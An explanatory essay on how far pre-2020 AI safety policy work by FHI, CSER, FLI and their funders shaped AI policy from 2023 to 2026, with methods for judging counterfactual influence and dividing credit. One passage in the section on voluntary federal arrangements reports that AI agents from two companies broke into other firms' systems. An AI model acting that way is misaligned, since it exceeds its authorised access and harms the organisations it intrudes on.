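# Assessing How Far AI Safety Policy Work Before 2020 Changed Later AI Policy

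## What was tried before 2020 and what policy came after 2023

AI safety is the field that works to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and AI safety policy is the part that tries to change what governments do. Between about 2014 and 2019, a small group of university centres and charities began this work. They worried mainly about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They thought AI far more capable than any that then existed might cause such a catastrophe. They wrote open letters, spoke to parliaments, published reports and sat on expert groups, mostly while other people considered the subject eccentric. From 2023, governments adopted policies that resemble some of what these organisations had asked for.

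People who followed both periods disagree about how far early work on AI safety policy led to later policy. It helps to list the two separately. "Early work" means AI safety policy activity before 1 January 2020. "Later policy" means laws, orders, institutions and international statements on AI that governments adopted, or had in force, from 2023 on, including some they have since dropped. A similarity between items on the two lists is a reason to look for a causal link, but it does not prove one, since governments might have done the same thing anyway.

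### Who did the early work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. It turned towards AI around 2011, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller. FHI peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history that Sandberg calls neither unbiased nor complete. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy then froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

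Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which started in 2012 and shares FHI's core concern, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which started in 2016 and studies the effects of AI more broadly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity founded in 2014, organised the best-known conferences and open letters.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, although Sandberg says much of the second grant went unspent because of the hiring freeze. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists two other Open Philanthropy grants: $30 million to the AI company OpenAI in 2017, and $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),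 a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington.

These five organisations shared people and money, so they do not count as five independent causes of later policy. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director, FHI researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants, and Open Philanthropy became FHI's largest funder.

### The early work by type

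The table gives the main items. The last column names the people each effort addressed most directly.

| Type | Date | What it was | Organiser | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | 2015 | Open Letter on Artificial Intelligence, in the same year as a conference in Puerto Rico | FLI | AI researchers |
| Principles | Early 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in California | FLI | AI researchers and companies |
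| Parliamentary evidence | No dates in Sandberg | Presentations by FHI staff to the UK Parliament, and by Allan Dafoe to a European Parliament subcommittee on security and defence | The parliaments, by invitation | Members of both parliaments |
| Address to diplomats | October 2015 | Bostrom speaks at the United Nations | UN, by invitation | National delegations |
| Report | 2014 | Chapter on existential risk from new technologies in the UK chief scientific adviser's annual report | UK Government Office for Science, with FHI authors | British ministers and officials |
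| Report | 2017 | *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* | Global Priorities Project, after a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry | Diplomats |
| Report | 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | FHI, with authors from several other bodies | Policymakers and AI researchers |
| Report | 2018 | Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI capabilities | FHI | Policy analysts |
| Expert-group seat | 2018–2019 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and FLI, joins the High-Level Expert Group on AI | European Commission | EU policymakers |
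| New centres | 2012 and 2016 | CSER and the Leverhulme Centre | University of Cambridge | Academics and policymakers |
| New programme | 2017 | Governance of AI Program, under Allan Dafoe | FHI | Researchers, later governments |
| New centre | 2019 | CSET | Georgetown University, with Open Philanthropy money | US security officials |

A few of the entries are less certain than they appear in a table. Sandberg names eight FHI people who presented to the UK Parliament but gives no dates, so some of those presentations may fall outside the early period. Timelines Wiki dates the launch of CSER a year later than Sandberg does, and the start of the Leverhulme Centre a year earlier.

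Little of this work was lobbying in the ordinary sense. Several of the items addressed researchers first and governments second, if at all. Sandberg describes the aim at FHI as field-building, which meant creating the people, organisations and funding that a new area of work needs, then handing the topic over once it could sustain itself. The effects of field-building would appear late and indirectly, through someone's career or an idea that had become respectable, so they are harder to trace than a clause in a bill.

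Governments were also active before 2020. Timelines Wiki records the Obama administration's own efforts to understand AI in 2016, the same year that technology companies set up the Partnership on AI, a joint body on responsible practice. Some AI policy was probably coming whatever FHI and its allies did, but it is unclear what kind it would have been.

### What happened in between

Nearly four years passed between the end of the early period and the first major policies of the later one, and much happened in that time.

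- **March 2020.** Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, publishes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers, two weeks before Britain's first lockdown. In Sandberg's view the pandemic made global risks far more vivid to decision-makers.
- **2020.** OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a large language model.
- **2021.** Former OpenAI staff start Anthropic, a rival AI company. The European Commission proposes its AI Act in April. FHI staff help to write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks.
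- **October 2022.** The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT. In the same month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses and takes with it the FTX Future Fund, which had begun funding AI safety that year.
- **March 2023.** FLI publishes an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems.
- **May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.
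- **Later in 2023.** Britain's new Foundation Model Taskforce gets to work. President Biden signs an executive order on AI at the end of October, and the first AI Safety Summit opens in England two days later.

The main alternative to the view that the early work mattered is that ChatGPT's release prompted governments to act. After almost a decade of letters and reports, the wave of government action came within a year of the release of a product that ministers could try for themselves. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes the release as opening a policy window, which policy organisations worried about advanced AI then hurried to use. The simplest version of this explanation implies that 2023 would have looked much the same without the early work.

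Not all the dates fit that version, however. The chip controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and the Commission had proposed the AI Act a year and a half earlier, though in a form that said little about general-purpose models. The public warnings of spring 2023 came after ChatGPT and drew on the alarm it caused, so they belong to the rival explanation. But FLI, which organised the first of them, is also one of the main names in the table above, so an assessor cannot fully separate the early work from the events of 2023.

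### The later policy and where it stands in December 2026

**International summits.** Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories, including the United States and China, and MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, describes it as heavily focused on safety. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. The Bletchley Declaration still stands, but the summits since Seoul have not carried its programme forward. The hosts called the Paris meeting of February 2025 the AI Action Summit and the New Delhi meeting of February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. The New Delhi Declaration stresses voluntary measures led by industry. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the American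 delegation went to New Delhi to argue for rejecting global governance.

The **AI safety institutes** are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain's grew out of the 2023 taskforce, and the United States set up its own in the same year. Both still exist, but neither has "safety" in its name any more. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre has gained work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists agreements that let the centre test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

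**US Executive Order 14110**, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, addressed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. CSIS finds that this inspired the thresholds in later state bills.

The EU enacted its **AI Act** in June 2024. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models late in the process, after ChatGPT's release, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Under the Act's timetable, those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. A code of practice explains how developers can comply. CSIS judges that the European rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law.

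**State laws.** In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful models able to shut them down. A year later Newsom signed a lighter successor, SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, that is, general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise the alarm. New York and Illinois followed:

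- New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that, by the account of Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely tracks the Californian law. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the fines as up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.
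- Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit and framework duties wait until 2028.

The state laws are the part of the list that is still growing and the part under most pressure. An executive order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration wants a light national law that would override them. Congress has not passed one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that agreement there was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation.

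**Voluntary federal arrangements.** In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model after the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The restricted release worried the White House enough that officials discussed compulsory review before release. The order that Trump issued on 2 June made review voluntary. Three months later, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still asking the president to publish the framework behind it.

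On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and that Trump called it "morally binding". No law backs the accord, although its text allows for one. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, and in December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also gives January dates for control standards and board reviews.

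The verdict therefore depends on the date chosen for the assessment. In November 2023 the early advocates appeared to be getting much of what they wanted. By February 2025 the American executive order had been revoked and the summit's title no longer included "safety". At the end of 2026 there are three state laws, an enforceable European regime and a voluntary federal accord. The accord came when it did because of hacking incidents whose dates no one could have predicted in 2017.

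### Why the answer matters

Funders have the most direct interest in the answer. Open Philanthropy committed nearly £15 million to FHI and $55 million to CSET years before any government had a policy on frontier models. If that money helped shape later policy, there is a case for funding small, odd-looking groups to work on problems that may be a decade away. But if the release of ChatGPT would have led to the same policies anyway, the money might have done more good elsewhere, or later.

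Leicht argued in December 2024 that advocates had pushed for binding rules too early, had provoked an organised opposition and would have done better to concentrate on building institutions such as the safety institutes. Leicht also expected the opposition in California to be more effective next time, but SB 53 became law ten months later. It was much weaker than SB 1047, however, which is closer to what Leicht would have predicted. Timing also matters on a smaller scale. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, cites an estimate that only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety in California's state legislation, and suggests that the field may therefore be a high-value place to get involved. Whether it is depends on how much a few people can change by getting involved early.

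Leicht notes that opponents have treated rules on testing models as regulatory capture, in which the leading companies help to write rules that suit themselves. These critics have some reason to find that the early influence was large, because that would support their accusation. So do former members of FHI, who would see a large influence as an achievement. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if one side had wanted the opposite answer.

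## What would have happened otherwise, and how to divide credit

A former FHI researcher and a critic of Europe's rules on advanced AI might agree that early work led to those rules. Nobody can check their claim until one of them states which rule, which piece of early work, and what Europe would have had without it. An assessor should settle these points before looking at any evidence, because the answer depends heavily on them and it is tempting to pick the most flattering version afterwards.

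### Choosing an outcome and something to remove

The outcome being assessed should be narrow, such as the compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, the creation of Britain's taskforce, or the timing of the first summit, which took place in November 2023 rather than a year later. Almost everyone who worked on AI policy before 2020 had some effect on "AI governance", and nobody could say how much. The effect of this earlier work can differ even within one policy. President Biden might well have issued some order on AI without help from FHI and its allies, but that order might not have included a compute threshold.

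The assessor must also choose what to remove. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the effort, and "the effort" can mean a document, an organisation or the whole movement. Take *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report from FHI and others. If only the report is removed, the people who wrote it would probably have made many of the same points in another paper. If FHI is removed, so is the programme that grew into GovAI, although some FHI staff would have found similar work at Cambridge. If the whole movement is removed, the Cambridge centre disappears too. Removing the movement probably makes the largest difference, but that difference is also the hardest to estimate, because the assessor has to imagine who else would have begun to worry about advanced AI as it improved.

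Each document can have had very little influence even if the movement had a great deal. For example, two institutes might each offer to brief the same minister, when one briefing is enough to persuade. If one institute were removed, the other would still persuade the minister, but without both, the minister would never hear the argument.

An assessor imagining what would have happened without the early letters and reports should leave everything else as it was up to the point where they are removed. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory is the centrepiece of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), insisted on this to avoid mistaking two effects of a common cause for cause and effect. Rapid progress in machine learning during the 2010s probably drew philosophers and governments to AI at about the same time, so early work and official interest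 might have grown together even if neither had affected the other. The assessor should keep that progress in place, and not reason that without the early work AI must have been less impressive and governments would therefore have ignored it.

### Whether a policy exists, when it came and what it says

In 2000 Lewis revised his theory of causation to cover "whether, when, and how" one event depends on another. Early work could likewise have affected whether a policy exists, when it came, or what it says, and a claim about one of these effects does not support a claim about the others.

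Jonathan Bennett's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why timing needs separate treatment. Rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would call the rain a cause of the delay but not of the fire. Similarly, a campaign that moved a summit forward by six months helped determine its date, but crediting the campaign with the summit itself would be an exaggeration.

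An assessor who is unsure about timing can list the possible changes in date, give each a probability, and take the average:

$$\text{expected change} = \sum_i p_i m_i$$

Here *m* is the number of months by which the effort brought the policy forward in each case, and *p* is the probability of that case. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the effort made no difference to the date, a 40% chance that it brought the policy forward by twelve months, and a 10% chance that it brought it forward by thirty-six. The expected change is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.1 × 36, or 8.4 months.

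The most likely single result is still no change, and 3.6 months of the 8.4-month average come from a case with only a 10% chance. If the assessor raises that chance to 20% and lowers the chance of "no change" to match, the average rises to 12 months. It is therefore better to publish all the probabilities than the average alone. An assessor should also revise them as evidence comes in, using the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the influence was real than if it was not.

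A head start of a few months matters more for a short-lived policy. Executive Order 14110 lasted a little under fifteen months, and an election determined when it ended. If early work brought the order forward by 8.4 months, it would otherwise have lasted only about six months. The same head start would be a much smaller share of the lifetime of a European regulation that may stay in force for decades.

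The formula also fails if the policy might never have come, because "never" can't be expressed as a number of months. The assessor can either count months up to a fixed end date or treat the possibility as an effect on whether the policy exists. Neither approach is safe as a general rule. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) compares American towns and counties where a vote on land conservation narrowly passed or narrowly failed. Places where it failed later held about 0.5 more such votes on average than places where it passed. Defeat therefore often means delay, but an average of half a vote also implies that many places did not try again. Local land votes are very different from AI law, though California's move from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53 looks like the same kind of delay, with a change of content as well.

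### When more than one cause was at work

We can test for causation by asking whether the outcome would have been different without a given cause, but this test fails in some well-known cases. One is overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to bring about the outcome. In the usual example, several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. The victim would still have died if any one of them had not fired, so the test implies that none of them caused the death.

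Pre-emption occurs when one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. For example, two assassins have the same target, and the second holds fire on seeing the first shoot. The first assassin killed the victim, but without that shot the second would have fired. Lewis's original theory can still count the first assassin as a cause by tracing the steps in between. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. This method fails in a later example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. Even when Suzy's rock is in mid-air, the breaking doesn't depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

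Philosophers have proposed many repairs, but Hitchcock (2007) judged "none entirely satisfactory". A policy assessor can manage without one by keeping counterfactual influence separate from contribution, which means playing a real part in producing an outcome, whether or not it would have happened anyway. Suzy contributed to breaking the bottle but had no counterfactual influence on whether it broke.

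Of these cases, simple overdetermination is hard to believe for most of the policy from 2023 onward. It would require early work to have been enough to produce that policy without ChatGPT, but years of letters and reports before 2022 had produced very little binding policy on advanced models.

Pre-emption is more plausible, at least in Europe, where ChatGPT seems to have overtaken a slower process. According to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*, the Council, where the EU's member governments sit, had just agreed to regulate general-purpose models when ChatGPT arrived and changed the debate. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the Commission, had already sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft that left out most AI systems. Risto Uuk of FLI similarly argues in Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* that legislators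 adapted a law they were already negotiating, and that the chatbot did not simply expose it as obsolete. FLI has an interest in that account. But Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. These accounts are compatible if ChatGPT mainly changed the content and urgency of rules that Europe would have had in some form anyway. They don't establish whether early work influenced the Council's decision.

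We should apply the same test to ChatGPT as to the early work. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls its launch a "focusing event", an event that concentrates public attention on an issue, and notes that OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E, attracted attention but did not resonate as much. Part of the difference was that Microsoft put the chatbot's functions into products people already used. Without ChatGPT, another company's chatbot might have caused a similar stir in 2023 or 2024. If so, ChatGPT itself mostly affected the timing, and the cause that mattered was the arrival of chatbots in general.

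Another possibility fits neither pattern. The shock may have made ministers want to act, while the early work supplied the people and proposals that determined what they did. Leicht's image of a policy window implies roughly this. Each would then have depended on the other for its effect, which makes it hard to divide credit between them.

### An invented example

This example illustrates the method with made-up probabilities that a government adopts a certain policy under each of four conditions.

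| What happened | Probability of the policy |
|---|---|
| Neither early work nor the shock | 0 |
| Early work alone | 0.05 |
| The shock alone | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

With both causes present, the probability is 0.80. Without the early work it falls to 0.50, so the early work's counterfactual contribution is 0.30. Without the shock it falls to 0.05, so the shock's contribution is 0.75. The two contributions add up to 1.05, which is more than 0.80, because 0.25 of the probability (0.80 − 0.50 − 0.05) depends on both causes being present and is counted in full for each.

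The Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit, avoids this by averaging each actor's added value over every order in which the actors could join. With two actors, there are only two orders.

| Order | Early work adds | The shock adds |
|---|---|---|
| Early work, then the shock | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| The shock, then early work | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.175 | 0.625 |

The averages add up to exactly 0.80. In effect, each cause keeps what it could achieve alone and takes half of the 0.25 that needed both. For *n* actors the general formula is

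$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all the actors and *v(S)* is what a group *S* would achieve without the rest. The bracket is what actor *i* adds on joining that group, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those members come before *i*.

The Shapley value can also divide credit in cases of overdetermination, where any one of several causes would have been enough. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either one had not invented it, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so the counterfactual contribution of each is zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

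It also has a weakness, because the result depends on how the assessor groups the actors. If the early work in the example is split between two organisations and has its effect only when both take part, each gets about 0.108, and their joint share rises from 0.175 to 0.217. If either organisation would have been enough, each gets about 0.067, and the joint share falls to 0.133. In both cases, the two organisations together do exactly what the single block did. Sempere describes a similar effect in which a charity that sends out vaccination reminders sees its credit drop from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when the government is counted as ten separate bodies. For organisations as closely connected as FHI, CSER and FLI, no grouping is obviously correct.

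### The dispute over Shapley values

A funder can use counterfactual influence to judge whether an effort made a difference, or would make one. Shapley values are better for adding up credit when several organisations claim the same policy, because the shares cannot add up to more than the total effect. People disagree about whether to use Shapley values to decide what to do as well. This debate has taken place mainly within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

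Sempere thinks that considering only counterfactual influence can lead donors to choose worse projects. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to give. They can fund a joint project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If each considers only counterfactual influence, joining appears to be worth 15 units, because the joint project needs both of them. They both join, and produce 15 units instead of the 20 they could have produced separately. The Shapley value of joining is only 7.5 units each, so on that measure they would fund the separate projects.

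But the example works only because Alice and Bob are both still deciding. If Bob has already paid for the joint project and cannot take the money back, Alice's $1,000 will produce 15 units there and 10 elsewhere, so a rule that steers her elsewhere is a bad one. Defenders answer that Bob's payment should now be treated as fixed. When only one person is left to decide, the two measures agree. Manheim, in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, accepts Toby Ord's suggestion that Shapley values apply while other people's decisions are still "live", and argues that large funders' decisions usually are, because each funder adjusts to what the others did last year.

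Manheim used the example of Covid-19 vaccines. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that a given team will be the only one to succeed is 12.5%. Across the three teams, this adds up to 37.5%, far below the 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds, so a funder who judged each team this way would undervalue the whole effort.

A reader answered with a case in which Shapley values give poor advice. Suppose a successful vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. The expected net gain is 2 units if one or two teams try, but only 1 if three do. With three teams able to try, each has a Shapley value of one third, which is better than nothing, so all three go ahead. A third team that considered its counterfactual influence would stay out, because it would add only 1 unit of expected benefit at a cost of 2. Another reader pointed out that a positive Shapley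 value shows only that trying beats doing nothing, and that a sensible team would compare it with other options. Manheim eventually conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for such choices and edited the essay, but did not accept that "just model counterfactuals better" was a useful reply.

A more practical objection is that the Shapley value is hard to calculate for policy work. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that it is right in principle for causes that achieve little until they reach a tipping point and then achieve a great deal at once. Political change is often like this. But calculating the value requires knowing what every possible combination of actors would have achieved, and nobody knows where the tipping point was. The invented example needed four probabilities, but ten organisations would need 1,024,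 one for each combination, and only one of those combinations happened.

A funder looking back at a grant from 2017 has a further reason to prefer the counterfactual measure, though it needs adjusting for what was known at the time. In the invented example, the early work added 0.30 with the shock and 0.05 without it, but nobody in 2017 knew that a shock was coming. If the funder had put the chance of one at 20%, the expected effect of the grant would have been 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.10. That figure is a fairer test of the funder's decision than the 0.30, which measures how things turned out.

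### Common errors

An assessor who starts from later policy and traces it back will find only early work that appears to have succeeded. Teles and Schmitt, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compare two American campaigns that had large resources and used similar methods. Health care reform passed in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They think luck may have been the main difference, and that most advocacy fails as the climate campaign did. A study of the health campaign alone would make its methods look far more reliable than they were. An assessor can avoid this problem by listing the early work first and following every item forward, including reports that nobody in government seems to have read.

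Substitutes, the people who would have done the same work if those being assessed had not, are the easiest to overlook. Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, shows how much adjustments of this kind can reduce a claimed impact. It estimates that the average pledger gives $100,000 over the life of the pledge. After discounting for delay, gifts to less effective charities and money that people would have given anyway, it claims about $15,000. Few assessments of policy work make any such deduction. In AI policy, the likely substitutes included officials in the Obama administration and the companies behind the Partnership on AI. They might have produced just as much policy with less in it about extinction. If so, the early work affected the content of later policy but had almost no effect on whether it exists.

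Substitutes matter for careers too. Sempere imagines a post worth 100 units of good that any of three idle, equally qualified people could fill. The organisation that created the post gets a Shapley value of 75, and each applicant gets about 8. By this reasoning, founding a programme such as FHI's Governance of AI Program could deserve much more credit than any one person's later work there, if nobody else was about to found something similar.

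Influence can also be harmful. Côté and Steuwer cite research in which up to 75% of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit, and some did measurable harm. They also describe how a charity's services can lead a state to cut back its own. Something similar could have happened in AI policy if ministries relied on outside institutes and put off hiring experts. Teles and Schmitt warn that early victories can mobilise opponents, and Leicht believes this happened with AI. Some critics say that early work sped up AI development, which would make it partly responsible for the shock it later benefited from. A timing estimate should therefore include the possibility that the work delayed policy. If the assessor in the earlier example moves ten percentage points from "no change" to "two years later", the expected gain falls from 8.4 months to 6.

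The conclusion also depends on when the assessment is made. A reviewer in December 2019 would have found almost no government policy on frontier models and might have judged the whole effort a failure, although field-building was always going to take longer than that. Teles and Schmitt recommend the longest feasible time horizon, partly because victories can also be undone. The American tax reform of 1986 looked momentous at the time but was undone over the following years. However, waiting makes the other problems worse. By 2026, the possible causes of any new AI law include the hacking incidents, lobbying by several large companies and the laws that other states have already passed, and an assessor has to imagine how seven years of such events would have gone without the early work.

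## What each kind of evidence can show

In a hypothetical case, a research institute claims credit for part of a law that came into force in 2024. The law requires AI developers to report serious accidents to the government, and the institute had recommended such a requirement in a 2018 submission to a ministry. Real claims about early work often look like this.

The claim requires that someone in the ministry received the submission, and that someone with a hand in the policy read it and took the idea from it. It also requires that the idea survived six years of changing ministers and drafts, and that the duty entered the law because of that idea. Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by checking for the evidence that each of these steps should have left. If any step did not happen, the claim is false, however strong the evidence for the others.

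The method needs a specific rival explanation, because "the submission made no difference" covers too many possibilities. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, illustrate this with a murder case in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. In the imaginary case, officials might have devised the duty themselves after ChatGPT's release, or found it in a 2023 report by the institute's former staff. A reference to the institute in the government's papers would be surprising if officials had worked alone, but quite likely if they had read the later report.

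Rival explanations can also be true together. Collier discussed mutually exclusive rivals in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), and added a note in 2019 that many rivals are not mutually exclusive. For example, the shock of ChatGPT may explain why the government legislated at all, while the submission explains why the law contains this particular duty. Fairfield and Charman prefer to turn such mixtures into mutually exclusive options that an assessor can compare, such as "mainly the shock", "both, but mostly the shock" and "both about equally".

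### The traces that influence leaves

Dates are often the most useful thing in official records. Minutes, attendance lists and successive drafts can establish who met whom and when a clause first appeared. If a 2017 draft already contains a reporting duty, a 2018 submission was not its source. A clause that first appears a week after a meeting is consistent with the claim that the meeting led to it, but officials may have called the meeting to discuss something they had already decided. Public records also tend to start late. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, imagines a researcher who sees a European proposal pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective. The groups might have had no need to lobby because they had shaped the text before the European Commission approved it.

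A citation in a policy document proves that somebody who worked on the document knew of the source and was willing to mention it, but not that anyone read the source closely or changed their mind. Officials can settle on a policy and then look for references to support it, and they sometimes cite a report to disagree with it. Laws rarely cite research, so the citations are usually in their supporting documents.

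The Overton database makes it easy to count how often policy documents cite a piece of research. Analysts working for Britain's research funders used it to study the impact case studies that universities submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research. They found an average of about a decade between the start of the research and the end of its impact. A count made in 2020 would therefore have been too early for most work from 2017. Counts can also be too high, because Overton includes documents from think tanks. When one AI safety organisation cites another, this can look like a policy citation even though no government was involved.

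Text reuse, where wording from an earlier document reappears in a later one, is much better evidence of influence if the wording is odd, such as an arbitrary number or a clumsy phrase. Two people rarely arrive at odd wording separately. Shared ordinary vocabulary is almost no evidence. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, a German study of EU lobbying, found that about 91% of the terms in the EU institutions' texts also appeared in interest groups' submissions. An assessor should search older documents too, since an institute and a ministry may both have copied from a third source, or the institute may have copied from the ministry. Even if the ministry did copy from the institute, it may have copied only a definition that nobody cared about. And if the institute persuaded a minister in conversation, legal drafters would have put the idea in their own words and left no match.

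Testimonials can explain why somebody changed their mind, which papers usually don't. But Dür points out that lobbyists like to claim impact, decision-makers like to claim independence, and people turn half-remembered events into tidy stories. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as "this person said X", not as X itself. The assessor then asks how likely the person would have been to say X if it were false. A retired official who writes a letter for a university's REF case study has little to lose by giving generous credit. Testimony is more convincing when it comes from a minister who credits others for something the minister could have claimed, or from anyone who names a meeting and a clause that others can check.

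Career histories can show that someone moved from an institute into government, but not what the person did there or whether the government hired them because it had already decided to act. These moves still deserve attention because someone who takes a government job may go on arguing for the same policy from inside. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of Washington lobbying, found that about 40% of the advocates were government officials.

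Grant records give amounts, dates and stated purposes. They are most useful for showing what an organisation intended before anyone knew the outcome, so that it cannot later claim to have aimed for whatever succeeded. They are a poor measure of effect, and sometimes even of activity, since a grant may not be fully spent, as happened with FHI's 2018 grant.

Freedom-of-information laws let people request emails, diaries and briefing notes that a government has not published. These can show what happened between a meeting and a draft, and occasionally they include a marked-up copy that settles a claim. But British ministries can withhold material about the formulation of policy, the American act does not cover Congress, and no request can recover a conversation that nobody wrote down. The wording of a request can also skew the results. If someone asks for every email that mentions one institute,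 that institute will appear throughout the file, whatever its actual role. A request for everything about the reporting duty would give a fairer picture, although the ministry is more likely to refuse it as too expensive.

### Four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of evidence by whether a true claim must pass the test and whether passing is enough to establish the claim. Collier explains how passing or failing each test affects the claim, and the table applies this to the imaginary reporting duty.

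| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly stronger | Slightly weaker | Ministry staff attended a seminar at the institute in 2018 |
| Hoop | Still possible, but not confirmed | Ruled out | The ministry had the submission before the duty appeared in any draft |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed, with rivals much weaker | Somewhat weaker | An odd sentence from the submission appears in the law |
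| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with rivals ruled out | Ruled out | A complete drafting file names the source of every clause |

BetterEvaluation, a website for professional evaluators, notes that evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence. Most claims about early work therefore depend on a few pieces of hoop evidence, many pieces of straw-in-the-wind evidence and perhaps one piece of smoking-gun evidence.

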